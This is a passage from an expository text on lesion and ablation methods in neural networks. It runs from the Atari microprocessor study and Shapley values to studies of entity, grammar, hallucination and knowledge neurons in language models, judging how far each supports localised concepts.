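Engineers understand a computer chip far better than anyone understands a trained network. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used a simulation of all 3,510 transistors in the processor from an Atari games console. They removed one transistor at a time and checked which of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall the chip could still start.

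Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. Someone using the usual reasoning from lesions would label those that stopped only one game as Donkey Kong transistors or Space Invaders transistors. Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". The transistors are parts of simple circuits that any program can use, such as those that add binary digits.

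Testing only three games makes the mistake easy. Suppose that a third of all games need a certain transistor, and that the experimenter picks test games at random. The chance that exactly one of three games needs it is

3 × (1/3) × (2/3)² = 0.44.

So the transistor will look specific to one game 44 percent of the time. With 20 test games, the chance falls to 0.3 percent. The same calculation applies to a neuron involved in a third of all concepts, if the experimenter tests it on only a few of them.

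The chip is weaker evidence about whether specialised neurons exist. Its designers made a general-purpose processor, so they had no reason to include a part for Donkey Kong. A network trained on thousands of texts about Obama might well develop a part for Obama, so some selective losses in such a network may be due to real specialisation.

Jonas and Kording think that lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as the same piece of arithmetic at every step, because a game uses too many operations at once. Chater and Ganis (1991) had made a related point after systematically lesioning a simple electrical system. They argued that a double dissociation in a system with separate modules typically will not reveal what those modules are.

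### When the same amount of damage has different effects

Lashley measured lesions by their size, but in a distributed network, lesions of equal size can have very different effects depending on how they are arranged.

In *Why Bilateral Damage Is Worse than Unilateral Damage to the Brain*, Schapiro, McClelland and colleagues trained a network to link the names, appearance and other properties of 48 objects. Its hidden units formed two halves, like brain hemispheres, with dense connections within each half and sparse ones between them. They then removed connections from one half or from both, keeping the total removed about the same. Even complete damage to one half had a fairly small effect, but removing 50 percent of the connections in each half made the network perform very poorly.

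They explain this with a simpler network, in which signals travel only from input to output. Damage to a half distorts its pattern of activity and also makes the pattern weaker. Suppose that an object's name and its picture originally produce identical patterns, so that the similarity between them is 1. If a fraction *R* of the connections into one half survives, the similarity within that half falls to about *R*. The half's influence on the overall similarity also shrinks in proportion to *R*. With surviving fractions *R*₁ and *R*₂ in the two halves, the overall similarity is therefore

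(R₁² + R₂²) / (R₁ + R₂).

| Connections removed from one half | Similarity after this damage | Similarity if the same damage is split equally between both halves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Removing all the connections in one half of the network does no harm by this measure, whereas removing only 50 percent of them does, because a half with no connections stops sending a distorted signal and the intact half takes over. So in a network whose memories are thoroughly distributed, a larger lesion can have a smaller effect, contrary to Lashley's principle of mass action.

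Patients show a similar contrast. People who had lost the front of one temporal lobe, at the side of the brain, had normal or nearly normal scores on comprehension tests, while most patients with partial degeneration on both sides did badly. Lashley damaged both hemispheres of the rats in his brightness experiments. If he had also included rats with damage on only one side, he might have found a weaker correlation between lesion size and errors.

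Schapiro and colleagues tested whether the result arose because each half held a spare copy of the other's information. They left whole units out of their analysis, either from one half or from both, and found no reliable difference, which counts against redundancy as the explanation. In the simpler network, then, one-sided damage did less harm than two-sided damage when they cut connections, but not when they excluded whole units. In the original network, it also did less harm when they removed whole units, because the dense connections within a half spread the distortion mainly to other units in that half.

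Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, list five common ways to simulate damage: cutting connections, removing units, adding random noise to the weights, adding noise to the activations, and shrinking all the weights. Researchers have often treated these as interchangeable. Small (1991), in *Focal and Diffuse Lesions of Cognitive Models*, had complained that researchers chose methods with little regard for the disease they were modelling. One model of aphasia, a loss of language, used noise spread over the connections, even though aphasia usually follows damage to one patch of the brain, for instance from a stroke.

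Matthew Lambon Ralph and colleagues had used two of these methods to explain two illnesses with a single network. Cutting connections made the network worse at naming things in general, as in semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of concepts. Adding noise to the weights harmed its naming of animals more than its naming of man-made objects, as often happens after the herpes virus infects the brain.

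Guest and colleagues repeated the simulation with two sets of training data, using 20 networks for each. Both sets described 48 objects by 216 yes-or-no properties. In both, animals resembled one another more than they resembled man-made objects, and had more properties on average. The researchers got the original result with one set, but with the other, cutting connections impaired the naming of man-made objects more than the naming of animals. They made 20 versions of this second set and found the same behaviour each time.

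In a different network, which modelled sequences of routine actions, all the methods except shrinking the weights had equivalent effects. Guest and colleagues suggest that the method matters when groups of items in the training data have different statistical properties. The concepts in a language model's training text surely differ in this way, so an ablation result is more convincing if it holds whether the experimenter sets a neuron to zero or to its average activation.

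### Two inputs that can replace each other

Ablating neurons one at a time can miss a redundant code, as in the three-neuron example for cats. A simpler case shows that attribution can miss it too. Take an output *y* that depends on two inputs:

y = min(1, a + b).

The output *y* is the sum of the inputs *a* and *b*, but never more than 1. If *a* and *b* are both 1, their sum is 2, so *y* is 1.

If either *a* or *b* alone is set to zero, the sum is 1 and *y* is still 1. If both are zero, *y* is 0. Ablating the inputs one at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters, although together they determine the whole output.

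The gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when an input changes by a tiny amount, also fails to detect them. Lowering *a* from 1 to 0.99 reduces the sum from 2 to 1.99, which is still above the limit, so *y* does not change. The gradient is therefore zero for *a*, and likewise for *b*. An attribution method that multiplies each input by its gradient assigns both a score of zero and leaves the output of 1 unexplained. Gradient methods for language models can fail in the same way.

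The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a way round this problem in 1953, for dividing the winnings of a team among its members. Start with both inputs at zero and restore them one at a time, giving each input credit for the increase it causes:

- If *a* comes first, it raises *y* from 0 to 1. Then *b* adds nothing.
- If *b* comes first, it raises *y* from 0 to 1. Then *a* adds nothing.

Averaging over both orders gives each input (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2. These averages are the Shapley values, and they add up to 1, the difference between having both inputs and having neither.

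For *n* neurons, the Shapley value of neuron *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

Here *S* is a set of neurons that does not include *i*, |*S*| is its size, and *v*(*S*) is the output when only the neurons in *S* are working. The sum runs over all such sets. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the neurons in *S* come before *i*. With two inputs, the sets for *a* are the empty set and the set containing only *b*. Each has a weight of 1/2, so the value is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2, as before.

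A share of one half does not reveal how the inputs work together. Three different rules give the same Shapley values when *a* and *b* are both 1:

| Rule | Loss from removing *a* alone | Loss from removing both | Gradient for *a* | Shapley value of *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, a + b): either input is enough | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| (a + b)/2: each input supplies half | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| max(0, a + b − 1): the output needs both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

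The last rule leads to the opposite mistake from the first. Removing either input destroys the whole output, so measuring by single ablation attributes all of the output to each input, and the attributions add up to 2. Comparing the loss from removing both inputs with the sum of the separate losses distinguishes the rules. A larger joint loss means the inputs can substitute for each other, and a smaller one means the output needs them together.

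The main drawback of Shapley values is the amount of computation they require. An exact calculation requires the output for every combination of neurons, and each additional neuron doubles the number of combinations. Ten neurons have 1,024 combinations, 20 have about a million, and 300, a small fraction of one layer in a language model, have about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Researchers can instead estimate the values from a random sample of orders, but this takes a lot of computation when many neurons are redundant. Suppose that any one of 10,000 neurons is enough to produce the output. Each neuron then has a true share of 0.0001, because it comes first in one of every 10,000 orders. Estimating that share to within about 10 percent takes roughly a million orders. If each order requires 10,000 runs of the network, that is ten billion runs for a single input. Treating groups of neurons as single units greatly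 reduces the computation, but gives only each group's contribution.

### Measuring contributions from many lesions

A cheaper approach is to lesion some of the combinations and fit a formula that predicts the rest. Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin, in *Who Does What?*, give each neuron a contribution *cᵢ* and add up the contributions of the neurons that survive a lesion. A curve *f* then turns this sum into a prediction of the network's performance:

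predicted performance = f(sum of cᵢ over the intact neurons).

The absolute values of the contributions add up to 1, and the curve never falls. The method starts with random contributions and finds the curve that best fits the measured performance. It then holds that curve fixed and adjusts the contributions, and repeats the two steps until the predictions stop improving.

To test the new method, the researchers built a network of ten neurons with several features meant to mislead. Neurons 4, 5 and 6 were partly redundant, so lesioning one neuron at a time did not reveal their importance. The activity of neuron 9 rose and fell with the network's performance but had no effect on it, so a measure based on activity rated this neuron highly. The new method avoided both mistakes using results from 64 of the 1,024 possible combinations of lesions. Its predictions for 230 test combinations had a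 correlation of 0.998 with the network's actual performance.

In the example with two inputs, contributions of one half each fit perfectly, with a curve that is 0 at 0 and 1 at both 1/2 and 1. The flat part of the curve shows redundancy that can't be seen in the Shapley values. But contributions of 0.6 and 0.4 fit just as well, because the curve could equal 1 at both 0.4 and 0.6. The Shapley values are always unique, and Ruppin, Claus Hilgetag and colleagues later adopted them to analyse multiple lesions.

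Aharonov-Barki and colleagues also used the contributions to measure how localised a task is, which was Lashley's question. Their localisation index is the standard deviation of the contributions divided by its maximum possible value, √((N − 1)/N²), which is reached when one neuron does everything. The index is 0 when the task is fully equipotential, meaning that all *N* neurons contribute equally. Among four neurons, contributions of 0.25 each give an index of 0, while contributions of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 give 0.58.

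They calculated the index for three networks that had evolved in a computer simulation to control agents searching for food. The results were 0.56, 0.35 and 0.47, so none was close to either extreme. Each network had a "command neuron" that switched the agent between different kinds of behaviour and was assigned a high contribution. Other neurons contributed too. In two of the networks, the neurons that controlled movement also helped to store information about what the agent was doing. In the third, they contributed almost nothing to the measured performance.

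Kayson Fakhar and Hilgetag later applied multi-lesion analysis to a small network that played an arcade game. They lesioned its neurons and connections one at a time and in combination. Single lesions gave biased estimates of what the parts contributed and missed contributions that lesioning several parts at once revealed.

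## Removing single neurons from trained networks

Experiments on trained networks seem to conflict on how much a single neuron matters. Removing one neuron lowered an image network's accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. In other image networks, the neurons that responded most selectively to one class mattered no more than the rest. Removing five neurons from a model that describes pictures left it unable to produce meaningful text. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the experimenters removed neurons and what they measured afterwards.

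### How the method changes the result

An experimenter who switches off a neuron must replace its normal activation with some other value. Zero is the simplest choice. But if the neuron is always strongly active, later layers never received a zero from it during training, and the network may fail for that reason alone. Using the neuron's average activation avoids this problem, but Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that averages did more damage than zeros in networks that classify small photographs. One possible reason is that many neurons are silent for most images. Suppose a neuron outputs 10 for one image in ten and 0 for the rest, so its average is 1. Setting it to zero changes nothing for nine images in ten, while setting it to 1 adds a small error for all nine. If the experimenter does this to hundreds of neurons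 at once, the errors add up.

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) instead replaced a neuron's activation with its activation on a slightly different input. In a grammar test, for example, they swapped in activations from "the keys", which calls for "are", while the model was reading "the key", which calls for "is". If a neuron's activation is 7 for the singular and 6.5 for the plural, the swap changes it by 0.5, while setting it to zero changes it by 7. The swap removes only what the neuron contributes to the distinction. Han and colleagues got similar results with zeros and averages, which makes their findings more convincing.

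Experimenters also choose how many neurons to remove. Removing one at a time doesn't reveal a neuron's role when other neurons carry the same information, as in the example of two inputs that can replace each other, and later layers sometimes make up for a missing neuron (self-repair). Many experimenters therefore rank the neurons and remove the top few hundred or thousand. This causes more damage but gives weaker evidence about any one neuron.

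Most studies compare the chosen neurons with an equal number of random ones from the same layers. That control is too easy to pass if the random neurons are nearly silent, because setting them to zero changes almost nothing. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter control. The researchers found neurons that served a particular language and replaced their activations with their averages for other languages. They measured how far this moved each neuron, relative to its normal variation, and then moved random neurons in the same layers equally far. In the model Llama-3.1-8B, moving the random neurons did only about 1 percent as much damage and harmed the target language no more than other languages, so the size of the change doesn't explain the damage.

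The measured damage also depends on whether accuracy is calculated overall or for each class. If a test has 1,000 equally common classes and removing a neuron makes the network misclassify every example of one class, those errors lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

### Selective neurons in image networks

Morcos and colleagues tested one network that reads handwritten digits and two that classify photographs. In the photograph networks, they treated each feature map as a neuron. A feature map is a single small detector that the network applies at every position in the image. They measured a neuron's selectivity as

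selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is its average activation for the class that excites it most and μ_rest is its average for all the other classes. A neuron that averages 9 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 8/10 = 0.8. The measure is 0 for a neuron with the same average for every class and 1 for a neuron that is active for only one.

They then removed each neuron in turn and measured how much the network's overall performance fell. In the digit network, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In the network trained on ten classes of photograph, it was −0.428, so removing more selective neurons tended to do less damage. Nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and Barrett (2018) concluded in a plain-language account, *Understanding deep learning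 through neuron deletion*, that "cat neurons" are no more important than neurons that respond to a confusing mixture of images.

Morcos and colleagues also trained some networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can learn only by memorising them. These networks lost accuracy faster than normally trained ones as the researchers removed more neurons at random. This fits the arithmetic of distributed memories, since the matrix memory also became more fragile as it stored more pairs. Memorising networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, lost little accuracy until the share of neurons removed exceeded the share that dropout had switched off, and then they deteriorated quickly. Morcos and colleagues had predicted this, assuming that such a network would make just enough copies of its information to survive dropout.

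In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) confirmed that a neuron's selectivity is a poor guide to how much removing it lowers overall accuracy, but argued that overall accuracy hides large losses in individual classes. They removed neurons from AlexNet, an image classifier, after training it to recognise 365 kinds of place. Removing a neuron that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but lowered accuracy by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 points for bedrooms. Averaged over all 365 classes, those two losses come to only about 0.1 points. Removing a neuron that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the neurons in one late layer, removing that neuron alone lowered accuracy for at least one class by over 10 points.

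The worst of 365 results will look bad partly by chance, so Zhou and colleagues added a control in which they ablated random directions, each a mixture of all the neurons in the layer. This did less harm to the worst-hit class than ablating single neurons did. If the network spread each class evenly over the layer, a single neuron would be no more specific to a class than a random mixture, so the result is good evidence against a hologram-like code in these networks.

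They also removed neurons in sets, choosing at each step the neuron whose removal most reduced accuracy on a particular class. Removing ten neurons this way cut accuracy on that class by more than 40 percentage points on average, while removing random neurons made almost no difference. Removing a more selective neuron also tended to cause a larger drop in accuracy on the class it affected most. So Morcos and colleagues were right about overall accuracy, but their result does not show that selective neurons are unimportant.

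The bed neuron detects beds, not bedrooms, and a bed helps to identify several kinds of room. This is composition in Olah's sense. Training also affects how local a network's code is. When Zhou and colleagues added dropout to the layer, removing one neuron did much less harm to the network's recognition of any class.

*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports a similar mixture in another image classifier, where some neurons mattered for most classes, some for particular classes and some not at all. In *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018) removed groups of neurons from a network that guides a robot's metal loop along a wire. Removing different groups affected the robot's movements differently, but never completely abolished a movement when only one group was removed. The paper compares the network to a brain that has specialised areas yet resists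 damage.

These experiments don't show that a network needs selective neurons to learn. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), single ablations can only test a network that was trained with the neuron present. Matthew Leavitt and Morcos therefore trained networks with a penalty on selectivity, and found that reducing selectivity made the networks more robust to natural corruptions of the images. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity is important early in training, so a neuron might help a network learn a class and matter less later. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) discusses a study in which single ablations suggested that selective neurons were unimportant, but removing many neurons together suggested that they were useful, possibly because other selective neurons compensated when only one was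 removed.

### How the entity cells were found

The strongest recent case for single neurons in language models is the work of Yona and colleagues on entity cells. They looked for each cell as follows:

1. They gave the model short prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of the name. A token is a word or a piece of one.
2. They subtracted the neuron's average over 399 general prompts and divided by its standard deviation over those prompts. The result, *z*, measures how unusual the activation is for that neuron.
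3. They scored each neuron by the square of its average *z* divided by the standard deviation of *z* across the prompts about that subject.
4. They took the neuron with the highest score in any of the 28 layers. For 198 of the 200 subjects, it was in the first six layers.

The score rises with the strength and steadiness of a neuron's response. With two prompts, a neuron with *z* values of 9 and 11 scores 10²/1 = 100, while one with values of 2 and 18 scores 10²/8 = 12.5. But a neuron with values of 5 and 5.1 scores about 510, although its average response is about half as strong as that of the other two. Yona and colleagues used two prompts per subject and acknowledge that this can make the results for individual subjects unstable.

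They then tested each candidate by "negative ablation", multiplying its activation by factors from 1 down to −3. A recall score of 1 meant normal recall, and the bottom of the scale was the model's performance when they replaced the name with an unfamiliar one. At a factor of −3, the score for Obama was 0.123, close to the score for an unfamiliar name. For 131 of the 200 candidates, ablation substantially reduced recall of the candidate's own subject without disrupting the model in general.

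Removing a neuron is the same as multiplying its output by zero, which is much milder than multiplying it by −3. If a neuron supplies a quarter of a readout, removing it leaves three quarters, while a factor of −3 leaves nothing. So a neuron that the model can do without could still pass the test, and some of the 131 might have failed if the researchers had only switched them off.

The comparison with Trump is also a weaker control than it looks, because multiplying the neuron's activation by −3 will change almost nothing if the neuron is barely active when the model reads about Trump. The model's good recall about Trump mainly confirms that the neuron is selective, which is roughly why the researchers chose it. A better control would change a different neuron's activation by the same amount while the model reads about Obama, as in the study of language-specific neurons.

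The researchers also ran the opposite experiment, switching on the neuron for a missing name, and this time they did include such a control. Switching on another subject's neuron almost never produced the right answer. But they tried nine strengths for each subject, up to 200 times the neuron's normal departure from its average, and reported the best, which they note may make the result too optimistic. Of the 131 subjects, 74 passed a stricter version of this test with a single neuron switched on, and allowing several neurons added only one more subject.

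### Does an entity cell recognise a name or a person?

Some evidence suggests that the neurons respond to more than spelling. The top neuron for Obama was the same for most misspellings of his name. The FBI had the same top neuron under its acronym and its full name, and Paris had the same one in several scripts. After the model was trained further to follow instructions, the top neuron was unchanged for 190 of the 200 subjects.

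But the published list of cells contains three pairs of subjects that share a top neuron: Japan and the Empire of Japan, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy and Helen of Troy. Both names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers recorded activations at the end of the name. The Madrid cell passed the ablation test for both the city and the club. So at least some entity cells seem to respond to a word that several subjects share, and the model must use other neurons to tell those subjects apart.

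The method also worked much less well in models from other families. Between 33 and 40 of the 200 candidates passed the ablation test in each of OLMo-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and OpenLLaMA-7B. Of the 40 that passed in Llama, only five restored knowledge of their subject when switched on. Either these models store names less locally, or their cells are harder to find with this score.

### Neurons for grammar

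In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025) looked for neurons that help Llama-3-8B choose a word of the right grammatical category. They collected unfinished sentences whose next word clearly had to be a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. They used an attribution method to find the neurons that most often ranked among the most influential for each category, then kept those that appeared more often for some categories than chance would explain. This left 5,228 of the model's 458,752 neurons, or 1.1 percent, spread over all 32 layers.

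They then disabled all these neurons together and checked whether the model's next word still belonged to the same category as before. As a control, they disabled an equal number of random neurons in each layer. They used 200 new sentences for each category:

| Original next word | Category changed, chosen neurons disabled | Category changed, random neurons disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 59.2% | 4.1% |
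| Verb | 46.3% | 4.5% |
| Adverb | 37% | 0.85% |
| Noun | 22.3% | 4.9% |
| Average | 41.2% | 3.6% |

The difference is far too large to be explained by the number of neurons disabled. But the chosen neurons had all ranked highly for their effect on the next word, and the random ones were not matched for this, so disabling the chosen neurons might disrupt any kind of prediction. A damaged model that often fell back on nouns would also produce a pattern like this one, with fewer changes for nouns than for the other categories. Because the researchers disabled the neurons for all four categories at once, the experiment cannot show that some neurons serve verbs and others serve nouns.

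To control better for general importance, Han and colleagues gave six large models 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning such as arithmetic, reasoning about physical objects, and reasoning about people. For each task, they found the 0.1 percent of neurons with the greatest estimated influence, then ablated those neurons during each of the other tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points on tasks in the same domain and 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. Ablating the neurons for language tasks lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than half a point elsewhere. All the ablated neurons were highly influential for some task, so general importance cannot explain the difference.

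This is strong evidence for specialised groups, but the groups are large. In a model with two million neurons, 0.1 percent is 2,000 neurons. Two tasks in the same domain shared only 12.9 percent of their top neurons on average, compared with 3.0 percent for tasks in different domains.

### Hallucination neurons

A language model hallucinates when it gives a plausible but false answer. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that fewer than 0.1 percent of a model's neurons could reliably predict hallucinations, and that changing the activity of these neurons affected how readily the model went along with what users asked.

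In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) tested this claim on two small Google models, Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B. They asked each question ten times and kept only those that a model got right every time or wrong every time. They then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart from the activity of 348,160 neurons, with a penalty that pushed most of the neurons' weights to zero. This left between two and nine neurons, depending on the model and the set of questions.

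These few neurons predicted hallucinations. Given one true and one false answer to biomedical questions, Gemma's classifier would rank the false one as more suspect 97 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The figure was 81 percent for general trivia and 63 percent for a set of questions from web searches.

But the penalty makes a small set of neurons look more special than it is. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation, and the classifier must give that signal a total weight of 1. This type of penalty adds up the sizes of the weights, so it is 1 whether one neuron gets all the weight or each gets half. If the neurons differ very slightly, chance details of the data can determine which one the classifier keeps. A penalty on the squares of the weights is lower when the neurons share the weight, because 0.5² + 0.5² is only 0.5. When Cavus and colleagues switched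 to this second penalty, at most a quarter of the original neurons remained among the top-ranked ones. Of the 22 neurons selected for Gemma across the three sets of questions, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with neurons that the classifier had left out, and no neuron appeared in all three selections.

Switching off the selected neurons had little effect. Gemma's accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6 to 47.2 percent, but it also fell to 48.2 percent when Cavus and colleagues switched off random neurons in the same layers. The choice of neurons accounted for about 1 point of the drop. MedGemma's accuracy on biomedical questions fell from 48.6 to 47.7 percent, but rose to 50.4 percent with the random control. Cavus and colleagues found the drops statistically significant and concluded that the neurons have a real effect but are not the only location for hallucination.

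Switching off the neurons lowered accuracy, which is also odd, because removing a cause of false answers should raise it. The neurons may instead affect whether the model answers or refuses, as the earlier study suggested. If the scoring counted refusals as wrong, a model that refused more often would score lower even if it made fewer false claims.

### Neurons that every task needs

In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. They showed it photographs of ten kinds of object, ranked its neurons by average activation, and removed them in order until the model collapsed. Removing five neurons was enough, and raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from about 2 to between 7,000 and 10,000. Removing five random neurons had a negligible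 effect.

The study even includes a count of four, but these are output channels of a layer, not neurons in the usual sense. Each channel combines contributions from thousands of neurons.

As the researchers removed the first four neurons, the model's descriptions matched the pictures less and less well, while its perplexity stayed stable. When they removed the fifth, its language collapsed completely. A second model, InstructBLIP, did not collapse until they had removed between 1,200 and 10,600 neurons, depending on the object in the pictures. This difference between two models of similar size shows that such networks are not all extremely fragile.

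Removing the same five neurons from LLaVA stopped it from describing dogs, trains and apples. An experimenter who tested only dogs might conclude that these neurons stored the concept of a dog. But they are more like the transistors whose removal stopped all three games on the Atari chip.

Language models without vision can collapse in the same way. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that removing three neurons was enough to cause this in some of the 21 models it covers. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) disabled 90 of the more than one million units in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and its scores on four tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and multilingual reasoning all fell to zero. They counted each row or column of a weight matrix as a unit, so their figures aren't directly comparable with counts of ordinary neurons. Replacing the units' activations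 with their averages was just as destructive as setting them to zero, so the model needs more than a constant value from them.

The knowledge test has four options per question, so random guessing would score about 25 percent. A model that scores zero must be failing to give usable answers, and may still have its knowledge. In Qwen3-8B, all four scores also fell to zero, but perplexity on ordinary web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5, so much of the model's ability to predict text survived. These results are evidence that the whole model relies on these units, but provide little evidence about where it stores any concept.

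### How the first three predictions fare

If a network spreads each concept evenly over many neurons, removing one neuron should do little damage to any concept. The damage should depend on how many neurons are removed rather than which ones, and a neuron's selectivity should not predict its importance.

| Study | One neuron does little | The choice doesn't matter | Selectivity doesn't matter |
|---|---|---|---|
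| Morcos and colleagues | Not tested for single classes | Not tested | Holds for overall accuracy |
| Zhou and colleagues | Fails | Fails | Fails for single classes |
| Yona and colleagues | Unclear, because they reversed the neurons | Not tested | Not tested against less selective neurons |
| Saki Norouzi and colleagues | Not tested | Fails | Not tested |
| Han and colleagues | Not tested | Fails | Not tested |
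| Cavus and colleagues | Not tested | Nearly holds | Neurons that predict well matter little |
| Lu and colleagues | Not tested separately | Fails, for every concept at once | Not tested |

The second prediction fits the evidence worst. In nearly every study that compared chosen neurons with random ones, the choice made a large difference. That rules out a code spread evenly over the whole network, but not one spread over hundreds or thousands of neurons. The first prediction matters most for the warning, but few studies have tested it fairly in language models. Of the studies in the table, only the one by Zhou and colleagues removed single neurons outright and measured the damage to particular classes.

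### Which concepts are local?

In language models, results for single neurons have been clearest for names and weakest for truthfulness. Results for grammar fall in between, and the group of neurons specialised for grammar includes more than a hundred in a typical layer.

This order has a plausible explanation. The link between a name and a person is arbitrary, so a model cannot infer who Obama is from the letters or from other names, and a neuron dedicated to detecting the name would be useful. A grammatical category depends on many clues in the sentence, and the model needs it for almost every word. Whether an answer is false depends on the question and on everything the model has learned about the subject, so there may be no single property for a neuron to detect.

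However, the studies differ in method as well as topic. Yona and colleagues searched for the single best neuron and chose popular subjects, for which they expected clear results. Saki Norouzi and colleagues collected neurons for four categories and tested them only as a group. Nobody has yet applied the same search and the same plain removal to names, grammar and truthfulness in one model.

Even among names, a neuron may be used for subjects that the researchers didn't test. Suppose a model can recall facts about 100,000 names, and the Obama neuron is also used for nine others. If the researchers picked their other 199 subjects at random from these names, they would have about a 2 percent chance (9 × 199 / 100,000) of including any of those nine, so they would almost certainly miss the neuron's other roles.

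### A store or a point on the route

If removing a neuron stops a network from recalling facts about Obama, the neuron may store those facts, or it may only pass on a signal that later layers need to retrieve them. Thompson faced the same problem with the interpositus nucleus in rabbits, which could have either stored the learned blink or provided essential input to the place that did.

The second explanation is more likely for entity cells. They are mostly in the first six of 28 layers, and each cell adds the same pattern to the model's internal state whenever it is active, varying only the pattern's strength. The Obama cell responds to his name in prompts about many different things, so later layers must determine whether the model outputs his wife or his birthplace. The pattern could still contain all the facts in superposed form, but a simple signal that identifies Obama would explain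 the results equally well. Yona and colleagues favour this view, and describe the cells as giving access to "distributed factual circuits".

To test whether suppressing the Obama neuron removes a fact about Obama or only blocks one route to it, an experimenter could ask about him without naming him, for instance by asking who was married to the 44th president of the United States. If the model answered correctly while the neuron was suppressed, the fact would have to be available elsewhere. If it failed, the experimenter would need to check whether the description normally activates the same neuron, because then the questions with and without his name would depend on the same route.

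## Attributing outputs to neurons and editing them

Ablating every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B one at a time would take 458,752 runs for a single prompt. Attribution scores estimate the importance of all the neurons from a few runs, and researchers have used them to look for neurons linked to grammar, languages and individual facts. The choice of score matters because a neuron can rank near the top on one and near the bottom on another.

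### Three scores and their questions

Let *a* be a neuron's activation and *P* the probability that the model gives to the correct answer.

| Score | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Activation size | a | How strongly does the neuron respond? |
| Gradient × activation | a × ∂P/∂a | How much would *P* fall without the neuron, if it kept falling at its present rate? |
| Integrated gradients | a × ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα | How much does *P* change as the neuron goes from zero to its actual activation? |

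Here ∂P/∂a is the gradient at the neuron's actual activation, and P′(αa) is the gradient when the activation is a fraction α of that. In practice, researchers replace the integral with an average over several steps, often 10 or 20.

The last two scores can differ greatly. Suppose that

P = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − 2a)),

an S-shaped curve. At *a* = 4 the probability is 0.993, and at *a* = 0 it is 0.047, so the neuron makes a difference of 0.946. But the curve is almost flat at 4, with a gradient of 0.013, so gradient × activation gives the neuron only 0.05. Integrated gradients follow the whole curve and give 0.946.

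When only one neuron changes, the integral equals P(a) − P(0), the drop in P from setting that neuron to zero. It therefore misses redundant neurons, just as ablating one neuron at a time does. Other versions scale the network's inputs or many neurons together, and their scores can differ from the ablation result.

A neuron's activation size doesn't measure its effect on the output, which also depends on later layers. A neuron with an activation of 9 has no effect if later layers give it a weight of zero, while one with an activation of 0.5 and a weight of 10 adds 5 to the output. A very active neuron can also raise the scores of all possible answers equally, which leaves their probabilities unchanged. Similarly, Thompson's group found that the hippocampus in rabbits became active during a habit that the animals could learn without it.

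### Knowledge neurons

Between 2021 and 2024, researchers tested whether attribution could locate knowledge mainly by applying it to facts. They used models much weaker than today's, but later studies still build on their methods.

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, studied BERT, a model that fills in blanks in sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is __". BERT has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each. They used 27,738 facts, with about nine wordings of each. For each wording, they scored the neurons by integrated gradients and selected those with at least a fifth of the top score. They then kept only the neurons selected for most wordings of the fact. For comparison, they repeated the search, scoring neurons by activation size instead.

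| Result | Integrated gradients | Activation size |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Neurons shared by two facts of different kinds | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Average activation, text expressing the fact | 0.485 | 2.472 |
| Average activation, random text | −0.018 | 2.244 |
| Change in the answer's probability, neurons set to zero | −29.0% | −1.5% |
| Change in the answer's probability, neurons doubled | +31.2% | −1.3% |

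The most active neurons were active on almost any text, and removing them barely affected the model's recall of the facts. The neurons chosen by integrated gradients were more specific, and removing them did affect recall.

However, we can learn little about BERT from the figure of four neurons per fact, because Dai and colleagues adjusted the cut-off for each kind of fact until the average was between two and five. Ablation also had only a partial effect. A 29 percent fall would lower a probability of 0.60 to 0.43, and the model might still give the right answer. The ablation test was less independent than it looks, because the score already estimates the loss from removing a neuron.

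### Causal tracing and rewriting a fact

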